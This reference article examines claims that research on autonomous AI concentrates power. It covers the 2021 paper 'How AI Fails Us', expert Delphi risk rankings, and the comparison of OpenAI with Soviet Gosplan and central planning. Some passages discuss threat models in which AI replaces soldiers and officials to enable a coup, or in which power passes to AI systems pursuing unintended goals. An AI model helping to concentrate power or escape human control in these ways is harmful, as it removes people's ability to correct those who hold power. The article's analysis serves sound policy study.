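# How research on autonomous AI may concentrate power, resources and decision-making

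## The claim and the terms it uses

An autonomous AI system is one that its makers intend to carry out whole tasks without human input or oversight along the way. Much of today's AI research aims to build such systems. Some critics, including Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues in *How AI Fails Us* (2021), argue that this aim concentrates money, computing power and decisions in a small group of people. Their argument is roughly that building the systems takes enormous computing power but few staff, so only a few organisations can do it, and a few people inside them choose what to build. If the systems then do the work of employees, civil servants and soldiers, the people at the top would no longer need anyone else's cooperation, and everyone else would lose the usual ways of making them change course.

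Autonomous AI could concentrate power even if it follows orders perfectly. Its obedience is part of the problem, because a workforce of obedient machines serves whoever gives the orders. This concern differs from the better-known fear that advanced AI will pursue goals its makers never intended. Research on making AI controllable does not determine who will control it.

Hadshar (2025) reports in *Extreme power concentration* that almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and that three men have a combined wealth of more than $1 trillion. But she also notes that power, though already unequal, is still widely spread, since no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. The critics fear that power will become much more concentrated than it is now.

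### Autonomy and augmentation

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the text. With a more autonomous system, the person enters a topic and waits. They no longer have to say which papers matter but, as Chan and colleagues note, they also lose the ability to do so.

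Chan and colleagues themselves prefer the word "agency", which they break into four features that come in degrees:

- underspecification: how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no person in between
- goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if it had one measurable objective to achieve
- long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over a long stretch of time

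Autonomy matches directness of impact most closely. A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator, but it touches only the product on the line, so it has plenty of autonomy and hardly any agency. A system that could replace a manager or an official would need a good deal of all four. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) adds permission as a condition, defining agentic AIs as systems that are capable of complex actions with little supervision and that someone has permitted to take those actions.

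Augmentation means designing technology to extend what people can do, alone or together, instead of replacing them. The personal computer is the usual example. An accountant with a spreadsheet gets through far more work than one with a ledger, and still decides what to calculate. The distinction is not always clear, since the same language model may help a translator in one office and replace one in another. The critics blame researchers' aims, so their claim will seem weaker to anyone who thinks the difference depends entirely on how employers use the technology.

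### Resources, decisions and power

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did not release GPT-4's weights, so customers used the model through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI could change it or switch it off.

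Concentration of resources means that a few people or organisations hold most of the capital, compute, data and skilled staff. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, a report critical of the large technology companies, gives an example. Around 2012, researchers saw that existing algorithms improved substantially with more data and computation. The large technology companies already had advantages in both, and they moved quickly to strengthen those advantages and to hire the people who could use the data and computation.

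Concentration of decision-making means that only a few people decide what to build, for whom, and when to release or stop it. Facebook had almost three billion users when Chan and colleagues wrote. Its owner, Meta, was already running recommendation systems that learn by trial and reward, and staff at that one company chose what the systems would maximise.

Concentration of power means that a few people can get their way even when everyone else opposes them. Dictatorships come close to this within one country. An interview with Hadshar by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that also publishes on global risks, includes a scenario involving AI in the United States. Elections continue, the candidate who offers the most attractive material benefits wins, and voters don't mind because they are getting rich, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes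 what everyone else hears and believes.

Power, resources and decision-making can each be concentrated without the others. A company may own most of the chips in a country and still comply with a court ruling against it. A minister may decide which software every hospital uses without owning any of it. Chip ownership figures alone are therefore weak evidence of who could override whom.

### The claim in four steps

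The following breakdown is this reference's own reconstruction of the argument.

1. Researchers who aim at autonomy have a reason to put more resources into the machine and to keep fewer people around it.
2. Resources therefore gather in few organisations.
3. The people who control those organisations choose the direction of the technology.
4. Systems that replace workers, officials and soldiers remove the leverage by which others could correct those choices.

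Step 1 depends on what counts as success. Siddarth and colleagues reason that if a laboratory wants to show that a machine is intelligent on its own, each person who helps the machine undermines the demonstration, while another thousand chips do not. Chan and colleagues observe that enlarging a system is in some sense easier than finding a new algorithmic idea, which could also explain the pattern. On that account, laboratories would grow whether or not they cared about autonomy, including those making aids for doctors. Public deliberation in Taiwan and volunteer editing on Wikipedia provide a contrasting test of step 1, since the organisers of these digital projects wanted more people involved.

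Step 2 is the easiest to check against figures, most directly by looking at how computing power is divided between companies and universities. The main evidence against step 2 comes from open-weight models and decentralised training (training one model on machines in many places, often with different owners).

For step 3, the history of OpenAI is evidence about who actually makes the decisions inside a leading AI company. A formal economic model gives conditions under which AI makes it efficient to centralise decisions. The record of central planning in the Soviet Union and China, and of attempts to plan by computer in the Soviet Union and Chile, is evidence about how well a few people choose once decisions are centralised, when the knowledge they need is spread among millions.

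Step 4 matters most, because without it the critics have described an unfair and perhaps badly run economy, but not a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument for it by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025). Economies, states and cultures have so far needed human labour, thought and consent to function, which gives strikes, consumer choice and votes their force. If AI removes that need, those checks may weaken. Soldiers can also act as a check by refusing orders. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. In *New 80k problem profile*, her own short account of the essay, Hadshar adds that automation could give small groups a large AI workforce while lowering the value of everyone else's labour. The proposals for a single AI project test step 4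 most directly, because they raise the possibility of a coup in which AI takes the place of willing soldiers and officials.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a demanding standard for establishing this step. They define permanent human disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. Delegating work to machines does not by itself meet this definition, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The definition covers humanity as a whole, but the same test suits a majority that loses control over a minority.

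Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that each link in such a chain needs its own argument. Doubts about each step compound, so someone who gave each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, would give the whole chain about a 24% chance. But one step can be wrong without making all the others wrong. If step 1 is wrong and resources concentrate simply because larger scale brings better results, steps 3 and 4 may still hold. In that case the danger would remain, though critics would have misidentified its cause.

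### Development, ownership and use

"Centralised AI" can refer to development, ownership or use. Development is centralised when a few organisations train the models. Ownership is centralised when a few parties hold the weights, the chips and the right to the profits. Use is centralised when a few people or systems make decisions on behalf of many. Each can vary without the others. One company, DeepSeek, developed R1, but anyone may hold a copy and use it for their own purposes. Outside AI, thousands of programmers at many companies wrote the Linux operating system and no single company owns it, but a government can use it to run a central register of its whole population.

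Rental housing in the United States is a case where only use is centralized. Many separate landlords own the buildings, but a single algorithm in effect did much of the pricing. Chan and colleagues cite 2022 reporting that this algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the country.

General-purpose models could extend this pattern to many more decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that when people hand their decisions to a handful of similar models with overlapping training data, mistakes that would have varied from person to person become shared across a few systems. Its example is Amazon, which made its in-house coding agent, Kiro, mandatory for most of its engineers. In March 2026, Amazon's online shop then failed several times within days. Internal documents tied the failures to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools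 were at fault. The company had also cut a large part of its corporate staff, which might have caused the failures on its own. The episode is therefore weak evidence about cause, but it clearly illustrates centralized use, with a great many engineers using one tool.

Remedies also differ by layer. A company that publishes its model's weights spreads ownership of the model but leaves training as centralized as before. A regulator who breaks up a dominant developer spreads development and ownership, but use may stay just as concentrated if the successor companies all sell much the same model.

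### Power for a few, or for nobody

Chan and colleagues distinguish two ways a community can lose the capacity to govern itself. In one, power concentrates in a few people. They call the likely winners the "coding elite", a term from Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade (2021) for software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors, who often move between these roles. Burrell and Fourcade argue that this group controls the algorithms underlying digital life and uses that power to influence politics for its own gain. Chan and colleagues expect that more agentic systems will extend the group's influence to work that software could not do when they wrote, such as running a business or deciding national economic policy.

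In the other scenario, power passes from people to AI systems without anyone seizing it. A government might hand taxation policy to a system. Or separate organisations might each delegate a little more because they benefit from doing so, with none thinking its own share large enough to worry about. People may then find that they specified the wrong objective, or that a system with the right objective behaves differently in new circumstances. They may also be unable to follow the overall plan behind a long series of decisions, even if they can analyse each decision on its own. Chan and colleagues draw on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that when people cannot know why an authority decides as it does, their consent loses its moral force. Chan and colleagues add that none of this is inevitable, since people would have to decide to cede the power.

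The critics' claim is about a few people gaining power, which is a different danger from everyone losing power to AI systems. A remedy for one danger can worsen the other. For example, a technique that makes AI systems reliably follow their owners' instructions helps prevent everyone from losing power, but it also gives a coding elite a better tool for gaining it. An elite could also win power over everybody else and later lose it to systems it does not understand.

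### How experts rank the risk

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. Participants rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, and 80 claimed expertise in power centralisation. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

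With no new safeguards, power centralisation ranked fourth in mean severity, at 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49, a gap too small to mean much. The mean probability of catastrophic harm from power centralisation was 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). When the whole panel picked their top three concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

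These numbers should be discounted somewhat. The category's full name is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so experts worried about inequality and experts worried about dictatorship both raised the same figure. Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. The panel also disagreed more than usual about power centralisation.

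The panel also rated a second scenario, in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against AI risks. Power centralisation fell to 11% and remained one of five risks above 10%. Competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers to race, started from a similar 16.6% and fell to 7%. Saeri and colleagues warn that larger falls may only reflect higher starting points, but these two risks started close together, so the experts may have thought concentrated power was the harder of the two to undo. One participant's explanation was that the organisations developing AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits, so their advantage reinforces itself and technical measures alone will do little to reverse it.

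## "How AI Fails Us", the 2021 argument

*How AI Fails Us* has seven authors, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political theorist Danielle Allen and Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher. Three of the others, Divya Siddarth, Glen Weyl and Kate Crawford, worked at least partly for Microsoft, whose investment in OpenAI is the paper's main example.

Siddarth and colleagues have no quarrel with neural networks as such. They think many of the techniques are useful, and object to what the leading companies want to build with them. They call their target "actually existing AI", meaning AI as companies in fact fund and build it. In 2021 they had three laboratories in mind: OpenAI, DeepMind (which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet) and Facebook AI Research. They attribute three commitments to these laboratories:

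- human competition: researchers measure progress by whether a machine matches or beats people
- autonomy: a machine counts as intelligent only so far as it works without human input or oversight
- centralisation: capital and decisions end up with a small group of engineers

On this account, centralisation follows even if nobody at the laboratories wants it, because the other two commitments create an incentive to add chips instead of people.

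### Mission statements as central planning

The evidence for the commitments comes mostly from the laboratories' own statements, which make a strong case for OpenAI but a weak one for DeepMind and Facebook. OpenAI's mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, and its definition of AGI explicitly includes both competition and autonomy: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, described his aim as "Solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else." "How AI Fails Us" takes him to mean that the intelligence will do the solving by itself, but he could just as well have meant that people would use it, as astronomers use a telescope. The goal it quotes from Yann LeCun at Facebook is only "Human-level AI", so it relies on his other work for evidence of a commitment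 to autonomy.

"How AI Fails Us" then rewrites the mission statements so that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that "universal central planning" benefits all of humanity, and DeepMind's is to solve central planning and then trust the planners with the rest. In central planning, one authority allocates an economy's inputs and outputs by order, instead of leaving this to prices and separate owners. The reasoning seems to be that most valuable work involves decisions that separate people now make, such as what a shop should stock or which patient a nurse should see next, and that these decisions would move to a few engineers if their systems did the work.

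"How AI Fails Us" also argues that planners and AI engineers both rely on numbers and miss what people on the spot know. This exposes both to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once people or systems are driven to maximise it. The paper's examples include giant cities that nobody wants to live in and Facebook's maximising of engagement, which it says helped fuel genocide in Myanmar.

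But a company that sells AI isn't much like a planning ministry. It buys chips and hires staff at market prices, its customers can leave for a rival, and it can go bankrupt. A supplier can also serve a whole economy without running it, as power companies do when they sell electricity to nearly every business without deciding what those businesses make.

The comparison becomes more accurate as those conditions fail. If one developer had no serious rival and used its systems to run businesses itself instead of renting them out, it would make a large share of the economy's decisions, and its managers would have few outside prices to help them correct mistakes. OpenAI's mission statement doesn't commit it to operating without serious rivals or to running businesses itself. The phrase "outperform humans" describes what the machines can do, but leaves open who gives them orders. AI is still more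 like planning than electricity is in one respect, because an AI company can set rules about what its product will and won't do for every customer at once.

Siddarth and colleagues anticipate the objection that capitalism, not AI, explains the harm. They reply that firms maximising clicks aren't even maximising profit, because clicks correlate poorly with whether customers are satisfied or intend to come back. They blame the habit of reducing a complicated aim to one number. This is a fair reply, but it also suggests that firms, unlike a planner, face a limit on the harm they can do, since a firm that annoys its customers should eventually lose them to competitors. Competition does much less to protect people who were never customers, such as a minority harmed by what others read on Facebook.

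### OpenAI compared with Gosplan

Siddarth and colleagues write that Microsoft, through OpenAI, invested $1 billion in a single year in developing GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020. They put OpenAI's staff at about 150 and infer that this must be one of the largest investments so small a group has ever directed. They compare it with Soviet investment in 1975, which came to roughly the same amount per employee of Gosplan, the State Planning Committee.

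"How AI Fails Us" doesn't include the calculation, but it is easy to redo. OpenAI's $1 billion divided by 150 people is $6.7 million each. Soviet capital investment was 129 billion rubles in 1978, 14% more than in 1975, according to a text in JPRS's *USSR Report Economic Affairs*, an American government series of translations. That implies about 113 billion rubles for 1975. Gosplan had roughly 50,000 employees, according to the CIA's April 1975 memo *Role of the State Planning Committee (Gosplan)*, so the investment comes to about 2.3 million rubles per employee.

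Converting this into dollars takes some guesswork. The official exchange rate in 1975 was about 0.72 rubles to the dollar, but the Soviet state set that rate, so it may not reflect what a ruble could buy. American consumer prices rose almost fivefold between 1975 and 2019.

| Case | Capital per year | Staff | Capital per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, if it spent everything in one year | $1 billion | 150 | $6.7 million |
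| OpenAI, if it spent the money evenly over five years | $200 million | 150 | $1.3 million |
| Gosplan in 1975, in dollars of the time | $157 billion | 50,000 | $3.1 million |
| Gosplan in 1975, in 2019 dollars | about $750 billion | 50,000 | about $15 million |

"Roughly the same" is therefore accurate only to within an order of magnitude, and only if OpenAI spent the whole billion in a year. OpenAI's figure is about twice Gosplan's without an inflation adjustment and less than half of it with one.

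OpenAI almost certainly didn't spend all of Microsoft's $1 billion on GPT-3 in a year. OpenAI (2019) announced the investment on 22 July 2019, ten months before GPT-3 appeared, and said it was for building AGI and developing a computing platform with Microsoft. At first, both companies declined to say whether the money was cash or credit for Microsoft's cloud service (*Microsoft to invest $1 billion in OpenAI*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, then said it was cash. He added that OpenAI would draw on the money as needed and planned to spend it "in less than five years, and possibly much sooner" (Silicon Republic, *Microsoft invests $1bn in OpenAI to develop Azure technologies*).

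The cost of later models also makes it unlikely that GPT-3 cost over a billion dollars in 2020. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that chips and staff were the two largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, and that each came to tens of millions of dollars. GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3, and the cost of the largest training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The paper projected that, if this trend continued, the largest runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027.

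The paper's claim that 150 people "exclusively directed" the money is also doubtful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said most of it would be spent on computing power, and the contract called for Microsoft to eventually become OpenAI's only supplier of computing power (SiliconANGLE, 2019). Much of the billion was therefore going back to Microsoft, the investor.

Even with perfect figures, capital per employee would be a poor measure of power. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, had around 25 people at its head office when it bought the manufacturer Precision Castparts for about $32 billion in 2016, though buying an existing company is different from choosing what to invent. Gosplan's employees didn't choose the Soviet Union's direction. Gregory (2018), in *Gosplan*, describes a body that turned the government's general directives into working plans for the ministries.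 The CIA called Gosplan's role technical and administrative, and said the Politburo settled the fundamental questions. Dividing by the Politburo's roughly fifteen full members in 1975 would put the Soviet figure above $10 billion per person. By the same reasoning, most of OpenAI's 150 staff weren't deciding how its money was spent.

The underlying point holds without the comparison with Gosplan. A company with about as many staff as a secondary school raised a billion dollars for a technology that its founders expected to change the world. Costs growing 2.4-fold a year multiply by about 80 in five years, and Cottier and colleagues conclude that only the best-funded organisations will be able to pay.

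### Does aiming at autonomy cause centralisation?

Siddarth and colleagues write that applying the vision of autonomous machine intelligence "necessarily implies centralizing decision-making authority". One way to test this claim is to sort real technologies by whether they are mainly autonomous or mainly augmenting, and by whether a few organisations control them.

| | Centralised | Dispersed |
|---|---|---|
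| Autonomous | Facebook's ranking of posts; the AGI that OpenAI describes in its mission | Industrial robots, which thousands of separate factories own |
| Augmenting | Google's search engine; Facebook as a way to keep in touch; AlphaFold | Personal computers; Wikipedia |

All four cells contain examples, so "necessarily" is too strong. Industrial robots are autonomous, but they have many different owners. The augmenting and centralised cell is a bigger problem for the argument, because the paper praises the technologies in it. It lists search engines and social networking among the technologies that came out of "alternative visions", and a handful of companies now dominate both.

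"How AI Fails Us" uses AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as its model of good practice. Computers already predicted protein structures better than people did, and medical researchers needed the results, so the system helped scientists instead of competing with them. But its development was highly centralised, since DeepMind built it with Alphabet's money and computers. DeepMind then let anyone use it by releasing the code and a free database of predictions.

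One possible reply is the example of social networks. "How AI Fails Us" argues that they began as tools for human relationships and turned harmful after their owners added data-driven optimisation and advertising. But by the paper's own account, optimisation became central only once the networks "reached scale and maturity", in the late 2000s and early 2010s, so they were already huge before the AI arrived. A likelier cause of concentration is that people join the network their friends are already on, which would favour a few large companies even if no one there had thought about machine intelligence.

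This doesn't rule out the weaker claim that aiming at autonomy makes centralisation more likely. The four filled cells can't settle that claim, because they don't show how many projects belong in each or how much funding those projects have. A better test would be to compare projects of similar size and check whether those seeking autonomy ended up with fewer people in charge.

The costs of frontier models count somewhat against the paper's explanation. If laboratories were trying to keep people out of their AI systems, they would probably spend heavily on chips and lightly on staff. Cottier and colleagues found that both were major expenses, each far above energy, which made up 2–6% of the total. The staff costs may, however, reflect a few very high salaries. Rivalry between laboratories would explain the spending at least as well. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, SiliconANGLE described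 the money as helping the company keep up with richer competitors such as Google and Facebook.

The paper also conflates two meanings of "autonomous", isolated and unsupervised. Part of its case is that intelligence is social. Siddarth and colleagues argue that a machine that works alone will be inefficient, because early humans improved their stone tools very slowly where they lacked institutions for communicating and remembering together. But an unsupervised system can still have plenty of contact with people. A purchasing agent might negotiate with a thousand suppliers a day and answer to no one at the company until the end of the year. It would draw on a great deal of outside knowledge, as GPT-3 did when it learned from the writing of millions of people. The argument about efficiency applies to machines that are cut off from others, while the worry about power applies to machines that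 nobody else can check or refuse to work with, even if they have a lot of contact with people.

### Displacement and reinstatement

To explain the economic harm, the paper relies on work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019), who split technology's effect on labour's share of national income into two parts. Displacement lowers labour's share as machines take over tasks that people used to do, while reinstatement raises it as technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines.

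For example, suppose an economy spends the same amount on each of 100 tasks, and people do 70 of them, so labour's share is 70%. If machines take over ten of those tasks, the share falls to 60%. If ten new tasks that require people later replace ten that machines were doing, the share returns to 70%.

In the United States, displacement and reinstatement roughly cancelled each other out from 1947 to 1987. From 1987 to 2017, displacement sped up, reinstatement slowed, and labour's share fell. Siddarth and colleagues also cite an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that automation explains 50–70% of the rise in wage inequality during this decline. They mention market power, weaker regulation and restrictive zoning as other causes.

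This is indirect evidence about AI. The paper concedes that automation in those decades did not use the tools now called AI, and connects the two through a robotics tradition that grew out of the AI research of the 1980s. The evidence also doesn't directly show that power is concentrated, because when labour's share falls, the gains go to the owners of capital, who include pension funds with millions of members as well as a few billionaires.

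### *Power and Progress* and its critics

Acemoglu extended the argument in *Power and Progress* (2023), which he wrote with the economist Simon Johnson. They claim that societies can choose between technologies that replace workers and those that complement them, and that powerful people have recently chosen badly. Reviewers' objections to the book are also relevant to the 2021 paper.

Noah Smith, an economics writer, gives the most hostile of these in Noahpinion's *Book review*. He points out that in Acemoglu and Restrepo's own study of industrial robots, exposure to information technology in general either had no effect on jobs and wages or raised them. He also lists studies from Canada, Spain, Japan and Finland in which employers that adopted robots or other advanced technologies took on more people. One covered Japanese nursing homes, where robots increased employment but existing nurses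 worked fewer hours and took home less pay.

These studies weaken the claim that automation reliably destroys jobs, but they don't refute it. Most of them cover individual companies, and a company with robots may grow by taking business from competitors without them. Total employment could then fall even if every company that adopts robots adds workers. Smith himself accepts that the overall effect on the economy is unknown.

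He also raises a historical objection to the critics' central argument. Acemoglu and Johnson blame textile machinery for stagnant wages in early industrial Britain, but incomes in China and Bangladesh rose quickly when those countries adopted descendants of the same machines. If the same kind of invention can accompany such different results, its inventors' aims can't matter all that much. The cases aren't quite parallel, since modern China could sell clothes to much richer countries than existed in 1800, but that is a difference in economic conditions, not in the machines.

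Smith's main complaint is that the book never shows that the "menu of technologies" exists. He finds no example of a government or union pushing a company towards a different invention for the sake of workers. Siddarth and colleagues have something close to one. In the 1960s J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted "man-computer symbiosis", ran a computing office at the Pentagon's research agency. He funded work that suited this aim, including a project that grew into the internet and Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which demonstrated the mouse and on-screen windows in 1968. So a public funder did choose to support technology that augments people, and it worked. It is less clear whether Licklider could have predicted the effect on jobs, since personal computers created work for programmers and web designers but eliminated many typists' jobs.

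Smith is also right that the book defines power too broadly. Acemoglu and Johnson define it as the ability to achieve one's objectives, so if two people want the same loaf, power determines who gets it. This covers both a slave owner's violence and an entrepreneur's persuasive article. Almost any success then counts as evidence of power, whereas the critics of AI are worried about something much narrower.

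### Is the agenda unproductive?

"How AI Fails Us" calls the pursuit of autonomous AI "unproductive" as well as dangerous. Acemoglu and Johnson similarly warn of "so-so automation", which replaces workers without producing much more than they did. Their standard example is supermarket self-checkout.

In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans accepts that companies can choose the direction of technology but disputes this assessment of AI. He cites gains of up to 50% for programmers using GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, and lower error rates in some medical applications. He argues that companies will adopt AI only where the gain is large, because they have to reorganise their business around it. He also sees no evidence that they are too short-sighted to value what experienced workers know. Hospitals continued to want more radiologists despite predictions that AI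 would soon replace them.

Copilot does not clearly support either side. Gans uses it against Acemoglu, but Siddarth and colleagues had already described it as a step away from autonomy, since the programmer remains in charge. It also ran on a descendant of GPT-3, which they treat as the extreme case of centralisation, so the same investment paid for both a model they oppose and a tool they like.

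"How AI Fails Us" argues that the same money and talent would have done more good if researchers had aimed to help people instead of matching them. Language models can do far more today than GPT-3 could in 2020, so the research was not "unproductive" in the sense of going nowhere. But high scores on difficult tests can't refute the paper's comparative claim, because they don't show what the alternative would have achieved. Productivity studies are more relevant, but a study of workers using an AI assistant measures augmentation, so any gain it finds supports the paper's argument as much as it undermines it.

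The paper's best economic argument gets weaker as machines improve. In a footnote, Siddarth and colleagues argue that automation does the most damage when a machine is about as good as a person. For example, if a clerk earns $20 an hour and could earn $15 in the next-best job, a machine that does the work for $19 saves the employer $1 and costs the clerk $5, so society loses $4 an hour. A machine that does the work for $2 saves the employer $18, which outweighs the clerk's loss. A machine far worse than the clerk harms nobody, since no one would buy it as a replacement. This implies that aiming for human parity is wasteful, but going well past it may not be.

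The $18 goes to whoever owns the machine, or to customers if competition forces prices down, and none of it has to reach the clerk. The critics could therefore be right about the concentration of power even if they are wrong about productivity. Very productive AI might even be the more dangerous kind, because it would give owners more wealth and less need for workers. Gans holds a similar view. He is hopeful about the technology but says he remains intensely worried about how political and business institutions make their choices.

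### Complementarity, participation and mutualism

Siddarth and colleagues propose an alternative they call "digital plurality", meaning many dispersed approaches to technology with no single end point. Their leading examples are Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in online deliberation. Digital plurality replaces the three commitments with three principles. Complementarity means technology should work with the people and institutions already doing a job. Participation means people should help set a technology's goals and share in the proceeds when it uses their data. Mutualism means separate projects should build on one another and on existing social institutions, without a master plan.

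Some of the paper's practical suggestions would make sense whatever the cause of centralisation. Paying people for data, or giving a community a say over models trained on its records, would spread money and control even if laboratories grow large simply because larger models work better. But asking researchers to give up the goal of automating human labour would help only if that goal is a major cause of centralisation.

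"How AI Fails Us" is skeptical of letting companies automate and then sharing out the profits, for example through a universal basic income. It questions whether governments would keep such promises, and notes that the companies pursuing AI do little to share power in the systems they are already developing. Smith, by contrast, thinks no panel of experts can predict whether an unbuilt technology will create more jobs than it removes, and would rather use wage subsidies, taxes on capital income and stronger bargaining rights for workers. These policies are simpler and governments have more experience with them, but they depend on a state that can still tax the owners of capital against their will. If AI removed the leverage ordinary people have over governments, these policies would be among the first to disappear.

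To address concentration directly, Siddarth and colleagues propose that developers measure how a technology affects the distribution of economic and political power, and publish the results alongside the environmental and social figures that many companies already report. The measurements would include the technology's likely effect on wealth, resources, access and the ability to make decisions, broken down by class and geography. Smith's doubts about prediction apply here too, though less to reports on systems already in use. A single score would also invite the kind of gaming that the paper criticizes elsewhere, because companies could improve the number without changing who has control. Separate entries for who trains a system, who owns it and who gives it orders would be harder to manipulate, and AlphaFold, for example, would do badly on the entry for training but rather well on the one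 for orders.

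## Central planning in the Soviet Union and China

"How AI Fails Us" relies on the view that central planning failed because planners couldn't know what millions of other people knew. The Soviet Union and China are the two largest tests of this view. Both governments ran most of their economies by order, and both countries had famines that killed millions of people. But the planners worked for rulers whom nobody could vote out or overrule, so not all of their failures are evidence that they lacked knowledge.

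### How Gosplan balanced a plan

The Soviet Union planned by "material balances". Gosplan drew up a balance sheet in physical units for each important good. The sheet for steel, for example, listed where the year's supply would come from and who would get it. Gosplan had to match supply and use for every good at once, which was hard because most goods go into making other goods.

Suppose an economy makes only steel and coal. Making a tonne of steel takes 0.5 tonnes of coal, and making a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel. Final users want 100 tonnes of steel and 50 tonnes of coal. If the planner orders those amounts, the steelworks will burn all the coal and the mines will use 5 tonnes of the steel, so users will get 95 tonnes of steel and no coal.

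The planner therefore raises each target to cover what users want plus what the other industry needed under the old targets. Steel becomes 100 + (0.1 × 50) = 105, and coal becomes 50 + (0.5 × 100) = 100. Meeting these higher targets takes more steel and coal, so the planner has to raise them again.

| Round | Steel target | Coal target | Steel left for users | Coal left for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
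| Start | 100 | 50 | 95 | 0 |
| 1 | 105 | 100 | 95 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 110 | 102.5 | 99.75 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 110.25 | 105 | 99.75 | 49.9 |
| Exact answer | 110.5 | 105.3 | 100 | 50 |

Manove and Weitzman (1978), in *Aggregation for Material Balances*, write the general rule as Xₜ = AXₜ₋₁ + D. X is the list of targets, A records how much of each good it takes to make a unit of every other good, and D is what final users want. They show that the targets approach the exact answer in any economy that can produce more than it uses up. They also tested the rule on Soviet data for 1966, grouped into 19 industries, using 20 randomly chosen sets of starting targets. The average mismatch fell to 22% of its starting level after one round, 3.5% after two and 0.88% after three.

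A few rounds would therefore have been enough, but Gosplan may not have had time even for those. There is no reliable count, but it probably completed one or two, since it wrote a new plan every year and ministries had to go back to their factories for new figures in each round. Soviet reformers later hoped that computer networks would speed this up. According to Linz's *Material Balances*, when goods still ran short, planners cut supplies to low-priority industries, usually those making consumer goods.

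The lists were also much too coarse. P2P Foundation's *Material Balance Planning in the Central Planning System of the Soviet Union* reports that Gosplan balanced 1,943 items in 1973, covering 70% of industrial production. Manove and Weitzman estimated that a fully detailed plan would have needed at least hundreds of thousands. A plan could include the right tonnage of steel and still leave a factory with a grade it couldn't use.

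The arithmetic also does not reveal false figures. If the steelworks in the example claim to need 0.6 tonnes of coal per tonne of steel instead of 0.5, the plan still balances, but with 117 tonnes of coal instead of 105.

### The calculation debate

A consistent plan can also be wasteful. There may be several ways to make steel, some using more coal and others more labour, and the balance sheets don't show which is best. Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, raised this problem in "Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth" (1920), a year before the Soviet government set up Gosplan.

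One of Mises's examples is a new railway. A private company can compare the money the line will save on transport with the money it will cost to build. If the state owns every mine and factory, nobody buys or sells rails and locomotives, so they have no market prices. Officials then have to compare tonnes of iron with hours of labour without a common unit. Mises concluded that rational economic planning was impossible under socialism.

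"Impossible" is a stronger claim than his argument supports. He shows that planners without prices will make mistakes, but not how large the mistakes will be, and the Soviet Union lasted almost seventy years.

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, credited Mises with forcing socialists to face the problem. He agreed that planners need prices but denied that prices require private ownership. In "On the Economic Theory of Socialism" (1936–37), he proposed that people keep choosing their own jobs and purchases while a planning board sets the prices of machines and materials. Factory managers would use the cheapest combination of inputs and expand output until making one more unit cost as much as it sold for. The board would raise the price of anything in shortage and lower the price of anything in surplus.

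Friedrich Hayek replied that the main difficulty is finding the cheapest way to produce, which Lange assumes managers already know. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek points out that this knowledge is scattered and keeps changing. He gives the example of a shipper who earns a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper's knowledge is valuable for only a few days and would never reach the planners' statistical office in time.

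Hayek thought that prices let people use such knowledge without anyone collecting it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, though few of them need to know that the mine has closed.

Prices also fail to reflect some needs, because they respond only to people who can pay. Amartya Sen, an economist who studied famines, found that many victims of the Bengal famine of 1943 were rural workers whose wages could no longer buy food. Their hunger didn't raise the price of rice, because they had nothing to offer for it.

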